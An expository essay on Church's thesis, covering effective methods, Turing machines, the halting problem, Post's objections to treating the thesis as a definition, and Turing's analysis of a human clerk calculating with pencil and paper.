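# Church's Thesis and the Limits of What a Person Can Calculate

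## What it means for a function to be effectively calculable

Church's thesis is a claim in mathematical logic about what a person can calculate by following rules. It concerns functions that assign a natural number (0, 1, 2, 3, …) to each natural number. According to the thesis, if a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could work out every value of such a function from a fixed list of instructions, then a Turing machine, a simple abstract computing device, could compute it too. Alonzo Church in the United States and Alan Turing in England reached the idea independently in the mid-1930s, and many authors call it the Church-Turing thesis.

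Turing wrote in 1948 that logicians agreed on Church's thesis. As a claim about human beings, however, it could still turn out to be false, and philosophers and logicians have imagined calculators who would refute it. Judging those cases requires knowing what counts as calculating by rule, what Turing machines are, and an example of a function that no Turing machine computes.

### Calculating by rule

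To multiply 47 × 36 by the school method, a pupil starts with the 6. Six times 7 is 42, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 4. Six times 4 is 24, and adding the carried 4 makes 28, so the first row is 282. The 3 stands for thirty, so the second row gets a 0 at the right-hand end, and the same routine then gives 1410. The two rows add up to 1692. The pupil needs the multiplication table up to 9 × 9, a rule for carrying and a rule for adding columns, but doesn't need to know why the second row ends in a zero. The same instructions work for forty-digit numbers, though they take longer to carry out.

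The standard example in logic is the truth-table test. Propositional logic combines simple statements *p*, *q*, *r* and so on into formulas using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". A tautology is a formula that is true whichever of its simple statements are true. To test a formula, a person writes one row for each combination of true and false simple statements, works out the formula's value in each row from fixed tables, and looks for a row where it is false. The formula "(if *p* then *q*) or (if *q* then *p*)" needs four rows. Its first half is false only where *p* is true and *q* is false, and its second half only where *q* is true and *p* is false. No row makes both halves false, so the formula is a tautology.

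With $n$ simple statements the table has $2^n$ rows, which for forty statements is more than a trillion. Nobody will ever fill that in. Logicians count the test as a method for formulas of any length all the same, because they care about what a person could do given enough time, paper and patience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) uses this test to illustrate the notion of an *effective method*, where "effective" is a term of art and has nothing to do with speed. Such a method meets four conditions:

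1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each of them finitely many symbols long.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result in finitely many steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except pencil and paper.
4. Carrying it out takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

The condition about steps requires a method to finish for every input but sets no limit on how long it takes, so a method that takes a billion years still qualifies. The condition about insight applies only to the person doing the calculation. Long multiplication meets it, even though inventing the method presumably took ingenuity. As Boker and Dershowitz (2022) put it in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, there is no limit on the ingenuity of whoever designs the method, but whoever performs it should follow unambiguous instructions and avoid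 any appeal to creativity. This condition is also the least precise of the four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list doesn't explain its key idea of working without insight. Much of the interest of Turing's and Church's work is that they offered exact notions to replace it.

### One method for every input

A function is *effectively calculable* if there is one effective method by which a person can find its value for any input. (Truth tables fit this pattern once somebody has numbered the formulas: the function gives 1 if the $n$-th formula is a tautology and 0 if it is not.)

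For a function $f$ to be effectively calculable, a single method $M$ must lead from $n$ to $f(n)$ for every input $n$. If each input could have its own method, every function would qualify. For example, if $f(5) = 12$, the instruction "write 12" gives the correct value for input 5. This instruction is finite and exact, takes a moment, and requires no insight to follow, and some such instruction exists for every other input. The order of the quantifiers therefore matters, because "there is a method that works for every $n$" is a stronger condition than "for every $n$ there is a method that works".

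The words "there is" also matter, because a method can exist without anyone knowing which method it is. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but it was still open in September 2026. That month, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*, a computer-checked proof of a weaker statement, in which the two summands need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats.

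Let $g$ be the function that gives 1 for every input if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and 0 for every input if it is false. This function is effectively calculable. If the conjecture is true, "whatever the input, write 1" is an effective method for $g$, and if it is false, "whatever the input, write 0" is one. A method exists either way, although mathematicians don't know which of the two it is. Someone who accepts only constructive proofs would reject the step from "true or false" to "a method exists". But the usual convention makes effective calculability a property of the function itself, so $g$ does not change from incalculable to calculable when somebody settles the conjecture.

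### Turing machines and recursive functions

A Turing machine has a tape and a finite table of instructions. The tape is a row of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and there is always another blank square when the machine reaches the end. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many internal states and scans a single square. The state and the scanned symbol together select an entry in the table. The entry either stops the machine or determines what it writes in the square, whether it moves one square left, one square right or not at all, and which state it enters next. The tape holds the input at the start and, if the machine stops, the output at the end.

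Here is a machine that works out whether a number is odd. The input $n$ is a row of $n$ strokes on an otherwise blank tape, and the machine starts on the leftmost stroke in the state "even".

| State | Scanning a stroke | Scanning a blank |
|---|---|---|
| even | erase it, move right, go to "odd" | write 0 and stop |
| odd | erase it, move right, go to "even" | write 1 and stop |

Given three strokes, the machine erases the first and goes to "odd", erases the second and goes back to "even", then erases the third and goes to "odd" again. It is now on a blank square in the state "odd", so it writes 1 and stops. For input $n$ this takes $n + 1$ steps. The machine can tell whether the number of strokes is odd or even without counting them, because it only needs to retain its current state from one square to the next.

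Suppose one entry is changed so that in the state "odd", on a blank square, the machine moves right and stays in "odd". It still behaves the same way on even inputs, but on odd inputs it keeps moving right along the blank tape forever and never produces an output. A Turing machine may therefore stop on some inputs and not on others. It *computes* a function only if it stops on every input with the right value on its tape.

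Turing's was one of three exact notions of calculability proposed in the 1930s. A function is *recursive*, in the sense that Kurt Gödel's work had made standard, if its values follow by substitution from a finite set of equations, in the way that $x + 0 = x$ and $x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1$ fix every sum. A function is *lambda-definable* if repeated substitution in Church's lambda calculus, a notation for functions, yields its values. All three notions cover exactly the same functions, though they look quite different. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the recursive functions are the lambda-definable ones. Turing, who learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper, quickly proved that the lambda-definable functions are those that his machines compute. "Recursive" can therefore stand for all three.

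### The halting function

Counting alone shows that some functions are not recursive. One can put all Turing machines in a single list, but Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century methods show that no list can include every function on the natural numbers. This argument does not give an example of a non-recursive function, and the standard one comes from asking which machines stop.

Every machine's table is a finite piece of text, provided everyone uses standard names for states and symbols. So the list can run from shorter tables to longer ones, in alphabetical order among tables of the same length. Call the $n$-th machine on the list $M_n$. The *halting function* $h$ is then

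$$h(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M_n, \text{ started on input } n, \text{ eventually stops} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

No Turing machine computes $h$. The proof assumes that one does and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose that a machine $H$ computes $h$. Started on any $n$, it stops after finitely many steps, scanning a square that holds the value $h(n)$.
2. Build a new machine $D$ by altering $H$'s table. Wherever $H$ would stop, $D$ goes into a new state, "check". In "check", if the scanned symbol is 0, $D$ stops. If it is 1, $D$ moves right and goes into another new state, "run", in which it moves right for ever whatever it scans. So $D$ stops on input $n$ exactly when $h(n) = 0$, that is, exactly when $M_n$ does not stop on input $n$.
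3. $D$ has a finite table like any other Turing machine, so it is somewhere on the list. Say it is $M_d$.
4. Start $D$ on its own number, $d$. By step 2, $D$ stops on $d$ exactly when $M_d$ does not stop on $d$. But $D$ is $M_d$. So $D$ stops on $d$ exactly when it does not stop on $d$, which is impossible.

Adding two states to a machine's table produces another machine, and the list contains every machine, so the assumption that $H$ exists must be false. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be drawn on a grid with a row for each machine and a column for each input. The halting function corresponds to the diagonal, where machine $n$ is given input $n$, and $D$ would need a row that differs from every row of the grid at the point where that row crosses the diagonal.

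A person can try to work out $h$ by hand by finding the table of $M_n$, ruling some paper into squares, and acting the machine out step by step. If the machine stops, even after five billion steps, the person sees it stop and writes 1. If it never stops, the person can never justify writing 0 by this method, because at every stage they have seen only that the machine has not stopped *yet*. Particular cases have shortcuts. The altered odd-and-even machine, for example, will clearly never come back from the blank part of its tape, and one could add a rule to catch that sort of behaviour, then further rules for other sorts. But the proof shows that no Turing machine has rules that deal correctly with every case.

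Some of the values that cause trouble depend on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. A machine can go through the even numbers in order, starting from 4, test all pairs of smaller primes for each one, and stop if it finds an even number that no pair adds up to. It stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presents a machine of this kind with 4,888 states, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports one with 25, whose construction has passed a formal check in the proof-verification program Lean. With a few extra instructions to clear its tape at the start, such a machine ignores its input. The modified machine has some number $k$ on the list, and $h(k)$ is 0 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1 if it is false. We can't count on finding out which by running the machine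 because, as *Computing the Noncomputable* points out, it may never halt.

But $h(k)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the instructions "write 0" and "write 1" gives it correctly, as with the function $g$. The same is true of every other single value of $h$. It is even true of the first million values together, because some list of a million zeros and ones is correct, and a person who had that list could read off the answers. So every individual value of the halting function is calculable in this sense. The obstacle appears only when we require, as we did at the start, one finite set of instructions that covers all of the infinitely many inputs.

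### Church's thesis and its converse

Church's thesis is that every effectively calculable function is recursive. Church proposed this as a definition in 1936, and Kleene introduced the name "Church's thesis" in 1952. The converse is that every recursive function is effectively calculable.

The converse, that every function a Turing machine can compute is effectively calculable, is easier to show because the machine's table is itself an effective method. The table is a finite list of exact instructions, and if the machine computes a function, it reaches the value in finitely many steps for every input. A person can carry out the instructions with a pencil, an eraser and enough squared paper, without understanding what they are for. The table therefore meets all four conditions, which a reader can check by working through the odd-and-even machine above by hand.

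Church's thesis is hard to establish directly because it covers every method that a person could follow by rule, including methods that nobody has thought of and that may look nothing like marks on a tape. It also equates an informal notion with a mathematical one, and logicians disagree about whether such a statement can be proved at all. Boker and Dershowitz describe the dispute. Kleene held that the thesis cannot be proved, since the original notion of effective calculability is a somewhat vague intuitive one. The logician Elliott Mendelson thought this inference "completely unwarranted" and pointed to other cases in which mathematicians have matched an intuitive notion with an exact one. Those who side with Kleene add that any proof must begin from assumptions about what effective calculation is, and so only moves the question to whether those assumptions are right. Mendelson's side can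 reply that every proof in mathematics starts from axioms. Both sides could agree, though, that a single clear counterexample would refute the thesis.

The proof about $h$ is a theorem about Turing machines, so by itself it leaves open whether a *person* might calculate $h$ by some rule that no machine table captures. Church's thesis rules this out, because it implies that if $h$ is not recursive, it is not effectively calculable either. Church and Turing both argued this way in 1936 about the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the problem of finding an effective method to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. First-order logic adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic, for which the truth-table test is such a method. Church and Turing concluded that no such method exists for first-order logic.

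In 1936 a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the thesis to be about what such human computers could do. On this *human reading*, "effectively calculable" means calculable by an idealised person who works by rule. Boker and Dershowitz separate it from a *physical thesis*, on which no physical device would let a person compute a function that is not recursive. Authors use the name "Church-Turing thesis" for both, which causes some confusion, because a new device could refute the physical thesis without refuting the claim about what a person can calculate with pencil and paper.

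If Church's thesis is read as a claim about what a person can calculate, a counterexample would be a function that a person can calculate by rule but no Turing machine can compute. The halting function $h$ is the obvious candidate, since it has been proved that no Turing machine computes it. An objector would still have to show that a person could obtain $h(n)$ for every $n$ by following one finite set of instructions, in finitely many steps each time, with pencil and paper and without insight.

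## Church's definition and Post's claim about human limits

In 1936 Church offered his claim as a definition, not a thesis, and a person with unusual powers of calculation can't easily refute a definition. Emil Post, a logician at City College in New York, objected within months that Church had made a discovery about human beings and was hiding it. Whether the claim is a definition or a discovery affects what would count as a counterexample, and whether there could be one at all.

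### Church's proposal and its supports

Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, wanted to prove that no effective method solves a certain problem. He needed to define exactly what effective methods can do, so he identified the effectively calculable functions with the recursive ones. According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Church had formulated the idea by early 1934 but first proposed it publicly in April 1935.

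In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church (1936) calls "effectively calculable" a "commonly used term", so his definition could be judged by how well it fitted the existing use. He thought he could show that it fitted well, "so far as positive justification can ever be obtained" for such a choice.

Church took the agreement between recursiveness and lambda-definability as one reason to believe that he had captured effective calculability in as general a form as its ordinary meaning allows. His case grew stronger when Turing's definition proved equivalent to both.

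The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alonzo Church* (2021) notes that the logician Georg Kreisel was not impressed by this agreement. The definitions could agree and still share a systematic error. They all describe step-by-step changes to finite arrangements of symbols. If people could also calculate by rule in some other way, every definition would omit it, and the definitions would still agree. The agreement does show that the class of recursive functions doesn't depend on one notation. But it is evidence about people only if at least one of the definitions correctly describes what people can do.

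Logicians had already seen one promising class turn out to be too narrow. In 1931 Gödel used the word "recursive" for the functions that logicians now call *primitive recursive*. One builds these up by substitution and by rules that give the value at $n + 1$ in terms of the value at $n$. They include addition, multiplication, powers and many other functions of elementary number theory. But Wilhelm Ackermann had found a function outside the class that anyone could calculate. As Shen (2020) recounts in *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky*, it continues the series in which multiplication is repeated addition and taking powers is repeated multiplication:

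$$\varphi_1(a,b) = a + b, \qquad \varphi_{n+1}(a,1) = a, \qquad \varphi_{n+1}(a,b+1) = \varphi_n(a, \varphi_{n+1}(a,b)).$$

So $\varphi_2(a,b)$ is $a \times b$, $\varphi_3(a,b)$ is $a^b$, and $\varphi_4(2,4)$ is already 65,536. With enough paper, a pupil could work out any value from these equations by rote. Yet no primitive recursive definition gives $\varphi$ as a function of $n$, $a$ and $b$ together. The wider class that Church used includes it, but the example shows why a definition shouldn't be trusted just because it covers every function people have tried so far.

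### The step-by-step argument and its gap

Church also argued more directly, from what it takes to calculate inside a system of logic. Such a system has axioms, and rules for deriving theorems from them. A function $F$ is *calculable within the logic* if the system has an expression $f$ for it, such that "$f(m) = n$" is a theorem exactly when $F(m) = n$. Church argued that every such function is recursive:

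1. A logic serves its purpose only if people can recognise its axioms and apply its rules, so the axioms and rules must be effective.
2. Church interprets this to mean that each rule is a recursive operation and that recursive functions list the axioms and the rules.
3. It follows that a recursive function lists all the theorems, one after another.
4. To find $F(m)$, go through the list until a theorem of the form "$f(m) = n$" turns up, and read off $n$. One always does turn up, because $F$ has a value for every $m$.
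5. This search is itself a recursive procedure, so $F$ is recursive.

Church set out to show that whatever people can calculate by rule is recursive, but in step 2 he assumes that every single application of a rule is recursive. Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, calls this assumption "Church's Central Thesis" and points out that Church gives no argument for it. Sieg calls it the "stumbling block".

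The halting function illustrates the gap. A logic could have just one rule: given $n$, write "$h(n) = 1$" if $M_n$ stops on input $n$, and "$h(n) = 0$" if it doesn't. Every value of $h$ then has a one-line proof, so $h$ is calculable within this logic. Church's step 2 excludes the rule because it isn't recursive. We would want to exclude it too, since nobody knows how to apply it. But if someone believed that a person *could* apply it, Church's argument would give them no reason to change their mind.

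Church knew that his argument depended on an interpretation. He gave a parallel argument about algorithms, in which a person writes down a series of expressions and works out each one from those before it. In a footnote to that argument, he wrote that without this interpretation or a similar one, it is hard to see how "algorithm" could have any exact meaning. That is a good reason to want some exact interpretation, but it doesn't show that this one covers everything a person can do by rule. Shagrir grants that it's hard to conceive of a logic whose individual steps are not recursive, but says that concluding from this that there is none needs a justification.

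The argument does establish that if each single step is recursive, nobody can compute a non-recursive function by combining finitely many such steps. An objector must therefore either find a single step that a person can take but a Turing machine can't imitate, or drop the requirement that the number of steps be finite.

Gödel rejected Church's proposal to define effective calculability as lambda-definability when he first heard it. In a letter to Kleene of 29 November 1935, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Church reported that Gödel regarded it as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel wanted to start from the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and show that they lead to one particular class of functions. He had also been cautious about his own work. In lectures of 1934, he said that the functions a finite procedure can compute seem to be those definable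 by recursions of a sufficiently general kind. He called this a "heuristic principle" and said that nobody could prove it while "finite computation" had no definition. Shen cites a later letter in which Gödel said he had not been at all convinced at the time that his notion covered all possible recursions.

### Post's two theses

Post made a similar identification fifteen years before Church published his. In 1920–21, on a fellowship at Princeton, he was looking for a single method to decide whether any given formula follows from the axioms of any given formal system. To make this manageable, he reduced formal systems to rules for rewriting strings of letters.

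Post eventually arrived at what he called *normal* systems. A normal system has one starting string, and all its rules have the same form: if a string begins with certain letters, remove them and add certain other letters at the end. For example, the system with the starting string 11 and the rule "remove 1 from the front and add 111 at the end" generates 11, 1111, 111111 and so on, which are the even numbers written in strokes.

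Post found that much more complicated systems reduce to normal ones, including the first-order part of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of mathematics from logic. The rest of *Principia* seemed very likely to be reducible too, although Urquhart (2008) notes in *Emil Post* that Post never worked out all the details. Post then proposed more generally that a normal system can generate any set of strings that a finite process can generate, provided that the system may use some extra letters for its working. Urquhart describes this 1921 thesis as equivalent to Church's under some plausible assumptions.

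A diagonal argument then seemed to refute the thesis. Post could list all the normal systems that generate strings of a single letter *a*. Let $D$ contain the string of $n$ *a*'s whenever the $n$-th system on the list does not generate that string. $D$ differs from the output of every system on the list, so no normal system generates it. But a person who had a method for deciding whether a given normal system generates a given string could test each string in order and so generate $D$. Either the thesis was false or no such method existed. Post kept the thesis and concluded that the method he had been looking for was impossible.

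Post published none of this at the time. He suffered from manic-depressive illness, spent years as a schoolteacher, and found little interest in logic among American journals. De Mol (2013), in *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens*, adds that he also held back because he knew the thesis would not convince people who lacked his long experience with these systems. He thought that establishing it in full generality was "not a matter for mathematical proof, but of psychological analysis" of how people carry out such processes.

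So when Post (1936) returned to the subject in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, he started from a person at work. His "worker" moves along an endless row of boxes, each of them empty or marked with a stroke. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, move one box to the right, move one box to the left, and tell whether the present box has a mark. A numbered list of directions settles what to do and which direction to follow next. If the first $n$ boxes to the right of the starting point have strokes in them, for example, these directions add one more:

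1. Move right, then follow direction 2.
2. If the box has a mark, follow direction 1. If it has none, follow direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

This is very nearly a Turing machine, though Post hadn't seen Turing's paper when he wrote. He expected, correctly, that his worker could compute exactly the recursive functions. But he also wanted "psychological fidelity", and people use more than one row of boxes and one kind of mark. He therefore planned "wider and wider formulations", each of which he hoped to reduce to the first. He considered allowing several ways of marking a box and giving the worker movable pointers. In one version in his notebooks, the worker operates in two dimensions. In a letter to the magazine *Inference*, De Mol mentions thousands of pages of notebooks in which Post pursued the programme.

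Post wanted to call the identification a "working hypothesis" until it succeeded, at which point it would become "a natural law". Even then, its support would be inductive, since nobody can check every process that a person might devise. Post wrote to Gödel in 1938 that the absolute unsolvability of his problem likewise rested on something like "physical induction".

### What a definition would hide

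Post thought the same applied to Church's proposal. He granted that Church and others had already taken it well beyond a working hypothesis. But he wrote that calling it a definition hides a discovery about "the limitations of the mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens" and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

His reason concerns what an unsolvability proof establishes. Nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only an unmarked ruler and compasses, but a person with a marked ruler can, so the problem is unsolvable only with a given set of instruments. De Mol quotes Post's remark that a proof about recursive functions is limited in the same way as long as recursiveness is just one criterion of solvability among others. According to Post, the recursive case is new because its instruments are in effect the only ones available to human beings.

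If "effectively calculable" *means* recursive, then "$h$ is not effectively calculable" only restates the theorem about Turing machines. If we add the claim that human methods go no further than Turing machines, then $h$ is absolutely unsolvable, though only relative to human beings, as Post recognised. In a letter to Church of 10 July 1936, he wrote that one could not "hide behind merely a definition", and he called it a "troubling thought" whether we have "so fathomed all our own powers" as to be sure of that claim.

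Church replied in a short review of Post's paper, printed directly after his 1937 *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He objected that effectiveness in the ordinary sense has no exact definition, so a hypothesis about it has no exact meaning either. If one defines effectiveness as computability by an arbitrary machine, subject to restrictions of finiteness, no working hypothesis is needed.

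Post did not change his mind. In a letter to Church dated 9 June 1937, which De Mol quotes, he wrote that he would bet 1000 dollars to one that every effectively calculable function is recursive, although it would take him five years to save the money. But he would not stake his "immortal" soul on it, as he would have to if he accepted Church's view of it as a definition. He was almost certain of the claim but wanted to leave room for finding out that it was false.

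Post seems to have the better of this exchange. Casares (2012), in *Proof of Church's Thesis*, asks us to suppose that somebody devises, tomorrow, a procedure for calculations beyond any Turing machine. Church's definition would then be wrong, so calling the thesis a definition does not settle the question but only sweeps it "under the carpet". Nor does a hypothesis need exact terms before anyone can test it. Long multiplication is a clear case of calculating by rule, and it was one long before 1936. An equally clear case that turned out not to be recursive would be enough. (Casares's own proof of the thesis is less persuasive, because he assumes from the start that a person's ability to follow rules is that of a Turing machine with a finite tape.)

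Kleene called the claim a "thesis" in 1952, a word that suits Post's view better than Church's. He also separated the claim from its converse, whereas Church's definition had combined the two. He also seems to have coined the name "Church-Turing thesis", in 1967. A thesis needs evidence, and Kleene sorted the evidence under four headings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists: the large families of functions that had proved to be recursive, the agreement of the definitions, Turing's analysis, and Church's arguments about algorithms and logics.

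### People or machines?

Post's claim was explicitly about people. Church's was less clearly so, since he mentions neither people nor machines when he proposes the definition in his 1936 paper. The prevailing view is that both Church and Turing meant calculation by people. Shagrir calls this the Gandy–Sieg account, after Sieg and Robin Gandy, a logician and former student of Turing's. In Gandy's words, they had in mind "calculation by an abstract human being" with aids such as paper and pencil. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* collects further statements of this kind, including one by Turing about problems that can be solved by "human clerical labour, working to fixed rule, and without understanding".

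The best argument for the account comes from the problems logicians were working on. They used formal systems to justify theorems, and proofs in such a system are worthless to people who can't check them. Shagrir imagines a supermachine that correctly reports whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, by means no human could follow. Logicians in the 1930s would not have accepted this as a solution to the *Entscheidungsproblem*.

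Shagrir also appeals to Church's 1937 review of Turing, which says that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions can count as a kind of Turing machine. But the sentence supports either side. Church begins the review with machines in general, "occupying a finite space and with working parts of finite size", and then introduces the human calculator as a particular case. His review of Post refers to "an arbitrary machine" and doesn't mention people. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, challenged the purely human reading in a 2006 article, *Did Church and Turing have a thesis about machines?* Church's wording suggests that he moved between people and machines without thinking the distinction mattered much.

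Shagrir accepts the Gandy–Sieg account of 1936 but argues that the notion has since changed. Computer science textbooks now state the thesis for computing machines in general. Hopcroft and Ullman, in their 1979 textbook, match the Turing machine with "our intuitive notion of a computer". Someone who cites the thesis today may therefore be making a different claim from the one logicians discussed in the 1930s. Post made the claim about human beings explicitly in 1936, so it doesn't depend on what Church intended.

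### What would count against the thesis

Suppose someone began giving correct values of the halting function for any machine we named. Whether this would refute Church's thesis depends on what kind of statement the thesis is.

Suppose a person found a way to get the values of a function that is not recursive. This would not refute Church's definition if the definition merely stipulates that "effectively calculable" means recursive. We could say that the person had found a way to get the values of a function that is not effectively calculable. A stipulation can be useless or confusing, but it can't be false. However, as Post pointed out, we could then no longer use results about effective calculability to show what people are unable to do.

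Church was probably doing something closer to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap later called *explication*, which replaces a vague notion with an exact one for the same purpose. An explication is good or bad rather than true or false. It should agree with the old notion in clear cases and be exact and fruitful. Mendelson compared the thesis with the modern definition of a limit, which has replaced the intuitive idea in mathematics. Our calculator would count against the explication if they were clearly working by rule, since "recursive" would then misclassify a clear case, as "primitive recursive" did with Ackermann's function. The comparison with limits is imperfect because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, logicians still speak of intuitive computability, which they would presumably have stopped doing long ago if the exact notion had replaced it.

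As an empirical hypothesis, the thesis predicts that no such person will be found. It would be hard to confirm that someone was calculating $h$. A million correct answers would not be enough, because a machine's table can hold any finite list, and we might be unable to check the zeros. We would have to examine the person's method as well as the results. Evidence for the thesis is also limited, because the idealised calculator has endless time and paper, and nobody can observe such a person.

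The thesis might instead be a conceptual truth that follows from what it is to calculate by rule. In that case no discovery about anybody's brain could refute it. If the person really did obtain the values of $h$, we would conclude that they were not calculating by rule. An opponent would need to find a mistake in the reasoning from the concept to the recursive functions, for instance by describing instructions that meet all four conditions on an effective method and still yield $h$. Gödel in effect complained in 1935 that Church had not supplied such reasoning. He seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing that Turing had arrived at his machines by analysing what a person does when calculating on paper.

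## A clerk with pencil and paper

Gödel had wanted an argument that starts from the accepted properties of calculation and ends with one particular class of functions. The closest to this is a few pages of Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing asks what processes a person doing sums can carry out. He splits the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further, then describes a machine that performs the same operations. He called the person a "computer", but "clerk" is less likely to mislead readers today. The clerk is an idealisation who follows rules with pencil and paper and never tires or makes a mistake.

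### What the clerk can do in one step

The clerk works on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, with at most one symbol in each square. Turing replaces the page with a tape, a single row of squares, because he thinks calculation never needs the second dimension.

The clerk can use only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so little that the clerk would confuse them. In a footnote, Turing makes this precise by treating a symbol as a region of ink inside a unit square. The distance between two symbols depends on how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other, with extra ink available from a supply outside the square. By this measure, any infinite collection of symbols includes pairs that are arbitrarily close together, so a clerk with any limit on eyesight would confuse some of them. Having finitely many symbols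 restricts the clerk little, because a string of symbols can serve as a new one. For example, we already treat 17 as a single sign, although it consists of two digits.

Long strings are harder to read. Most people can't tell without counting whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing therefore supposes a bound, $B$, on the number of squares the clerk can observe at one moment. The clerk has to look several times to take in more.

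The clerk's next step depends on the observed symbols and on the clerk's "state of mind". When adding a column of digits, for example, it matters whether the clerk is carrying 1. Turing assumes that only finitely many states of mind matter because, as with symbols, if there were infinitely many, some would be so close that the clerk would confuse them. A clerk who needs to keep track of something more complicated can write it on the tape, which always has room.

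A single operation then does one of two things, and either may come with a change in the clerk's state of mind:

- The clerk changes one symbol, in a square that the clerk is observing.
- The clerk stops observing one square and observes another instead. The new square lies at most $L$ squares from one that was already under observation.

Turing considers whether the clerk could also jump straight to a distant square if it had a special mark on it. He argues that if the marks are single symbols, there are only finitely many of them, and the marked squares can be counted among the observed ones. If the marks are long strings, finding the right one takes more than one step. His example is a very long paper that cites "Theorem 157767733443477". To find the theorem, the reader would have to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

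Suppose that the clerk uses $k$ symbols, counting the blank as one, and has $m$ relevant states of mind. Each of the $B$ observed squares holds one of the $k$ symbols, so the clerk can face at most $m \times k^B$ different situations. In each situation, the rules determine what the clerk does next. A finite table can therefore describe everything the clerk does in the calculation, however long it goes on. We don't need to know the values of $B$ and $L$, as long as both are finite and stay the same throughout.

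This table already describes a machine that has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind, scans $B$ squares at once, and makes the same changes and moves as the clerk.

### One sum done twice

A clerk who adds 47 and 36 on a page writes one number under the other and the answer below. On a tape, the clerk can write the same sum column by column and give each column three squares: one for the top digit, one for the bottom digit and one for the answer. With □ for a blank, the tape starts as

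4 3 □ 7 6 □

The clerk observes three squares at a time, so $B = 3$, and begins in the state "no carry" with the units. An ordinary Turing machine scans only one square at a time and begins on the 7, also in a state called "no carry".

| | Clerk | Ordinary Turing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Units | sees 7, 6 and a blank; writes 3; shifts attention three squares left, one observed square at a time; is now in the state "carry" | reads 7, moves right into the state "7 so far"; reads 6, moves right into the state "total 13"; writes 3; goes back five squares; is now in the state "carry" |
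| Tens | sees 4, 3 and a blank; writes 8; shifts attention as before; is now in the state "no carry" | reads 4, moves right into the state "5 so far"; reads 3, moves right into the state "total 8"; writes 8; goes back five squares; is now in the state "no carry" |
| End | sees three blanks and stops | reads a blank and stops |

The tape ends as 4 3 8 7 6 3, and every third square holds a digit of the answer, 83. The clerk takes 9 steps and the machine takes 17, counting each write, each move and the final stop as one step.

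Both methods work for numbers of any length, if the shorter number has zeros added in front. The clerk needs eight states of mind: two for adding, with and without a carry, and six for keeping the place while moving attention to the next column. The machine needs 43 states, because its state has to hold what the clerk sees at a glance. When the machine reaches the 6, it can no longer read the 7, so only its state, "7 so far", keeps a record of that digit.

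### From several squares to one

In this sum the three observed squares are always side by side. In other calculations they may drift apart, with one at the start of the tape and another a thousand squares along. Turing wrote only that machines with $B$ scanned squares "do not differ very essentially" from ordinary ones, and left it to the reader to see why. One way to fill this in is to give the ordinary machine some extra symbols. Each of the clerk's symbols gets additional versions with marks on them, which show whether the clerk is observing that square, and two more symbols fence off the part of the tape in use. The machine imitates a single step of the clerk as follows:

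1. It sweeps from the left fence to the right fence. At each marked square it goes into a new state that records the symbol there.
2. Its state now contains the clerk's state of mind and all the observed symbols, so it corresponds to one entry in the clerk's table.
3. It sweeps back and carries out that entry. Either it replaces one symbol, or it shifts a mark by counting off at most $L$ squares, and moves a fence outwards if it needs more room.
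4. It goes into a state for the clerk's new state of mind and starts again.

The machine needs a great many states, but finitely many, because $m$, $k$, $B$ and $L$ are all finite. It may take thousands of steps to reproduce one of the clerk's. This doesn't matter for Church's thesis, which sets no limit on time.

If a clerk could calculate the halting function $h$, we could turn the clerk's table of rules into a Turing machine that computes $h$, and no such machine exists. The clerk can find each 1 by acting out $M_n$ on paper until it halts, but no set of rules gives all the 0s. Turing saw that people might still be able to calculate individual values. He discussed a similar sequence, whose $n$-th figure records whether the machine with number $n$ goes on producing figures for ever. As far as he knew, people might be able to calculate as many of its figures as they liked, but not "by a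 uniform process". Every so often they would need an essentially new method, whereas a clerk must have the whole method at the start.

### A note in place of a state of mind

Many readers have found the claim about states of mind the weakest part of the argument. *Human and Machine Computation* (Szabó, 2017) names Post, Gödel and Kreisel among them, and *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) also calls the claim debatable. A mind contains moods, images and half-formed ideas, and it isn't obvious that these come in a finite number of kinds. The reply that very similar states would get confused is less convincing for minds than for written symbols, since Turing offers no measure of how far apart two states of mind are.

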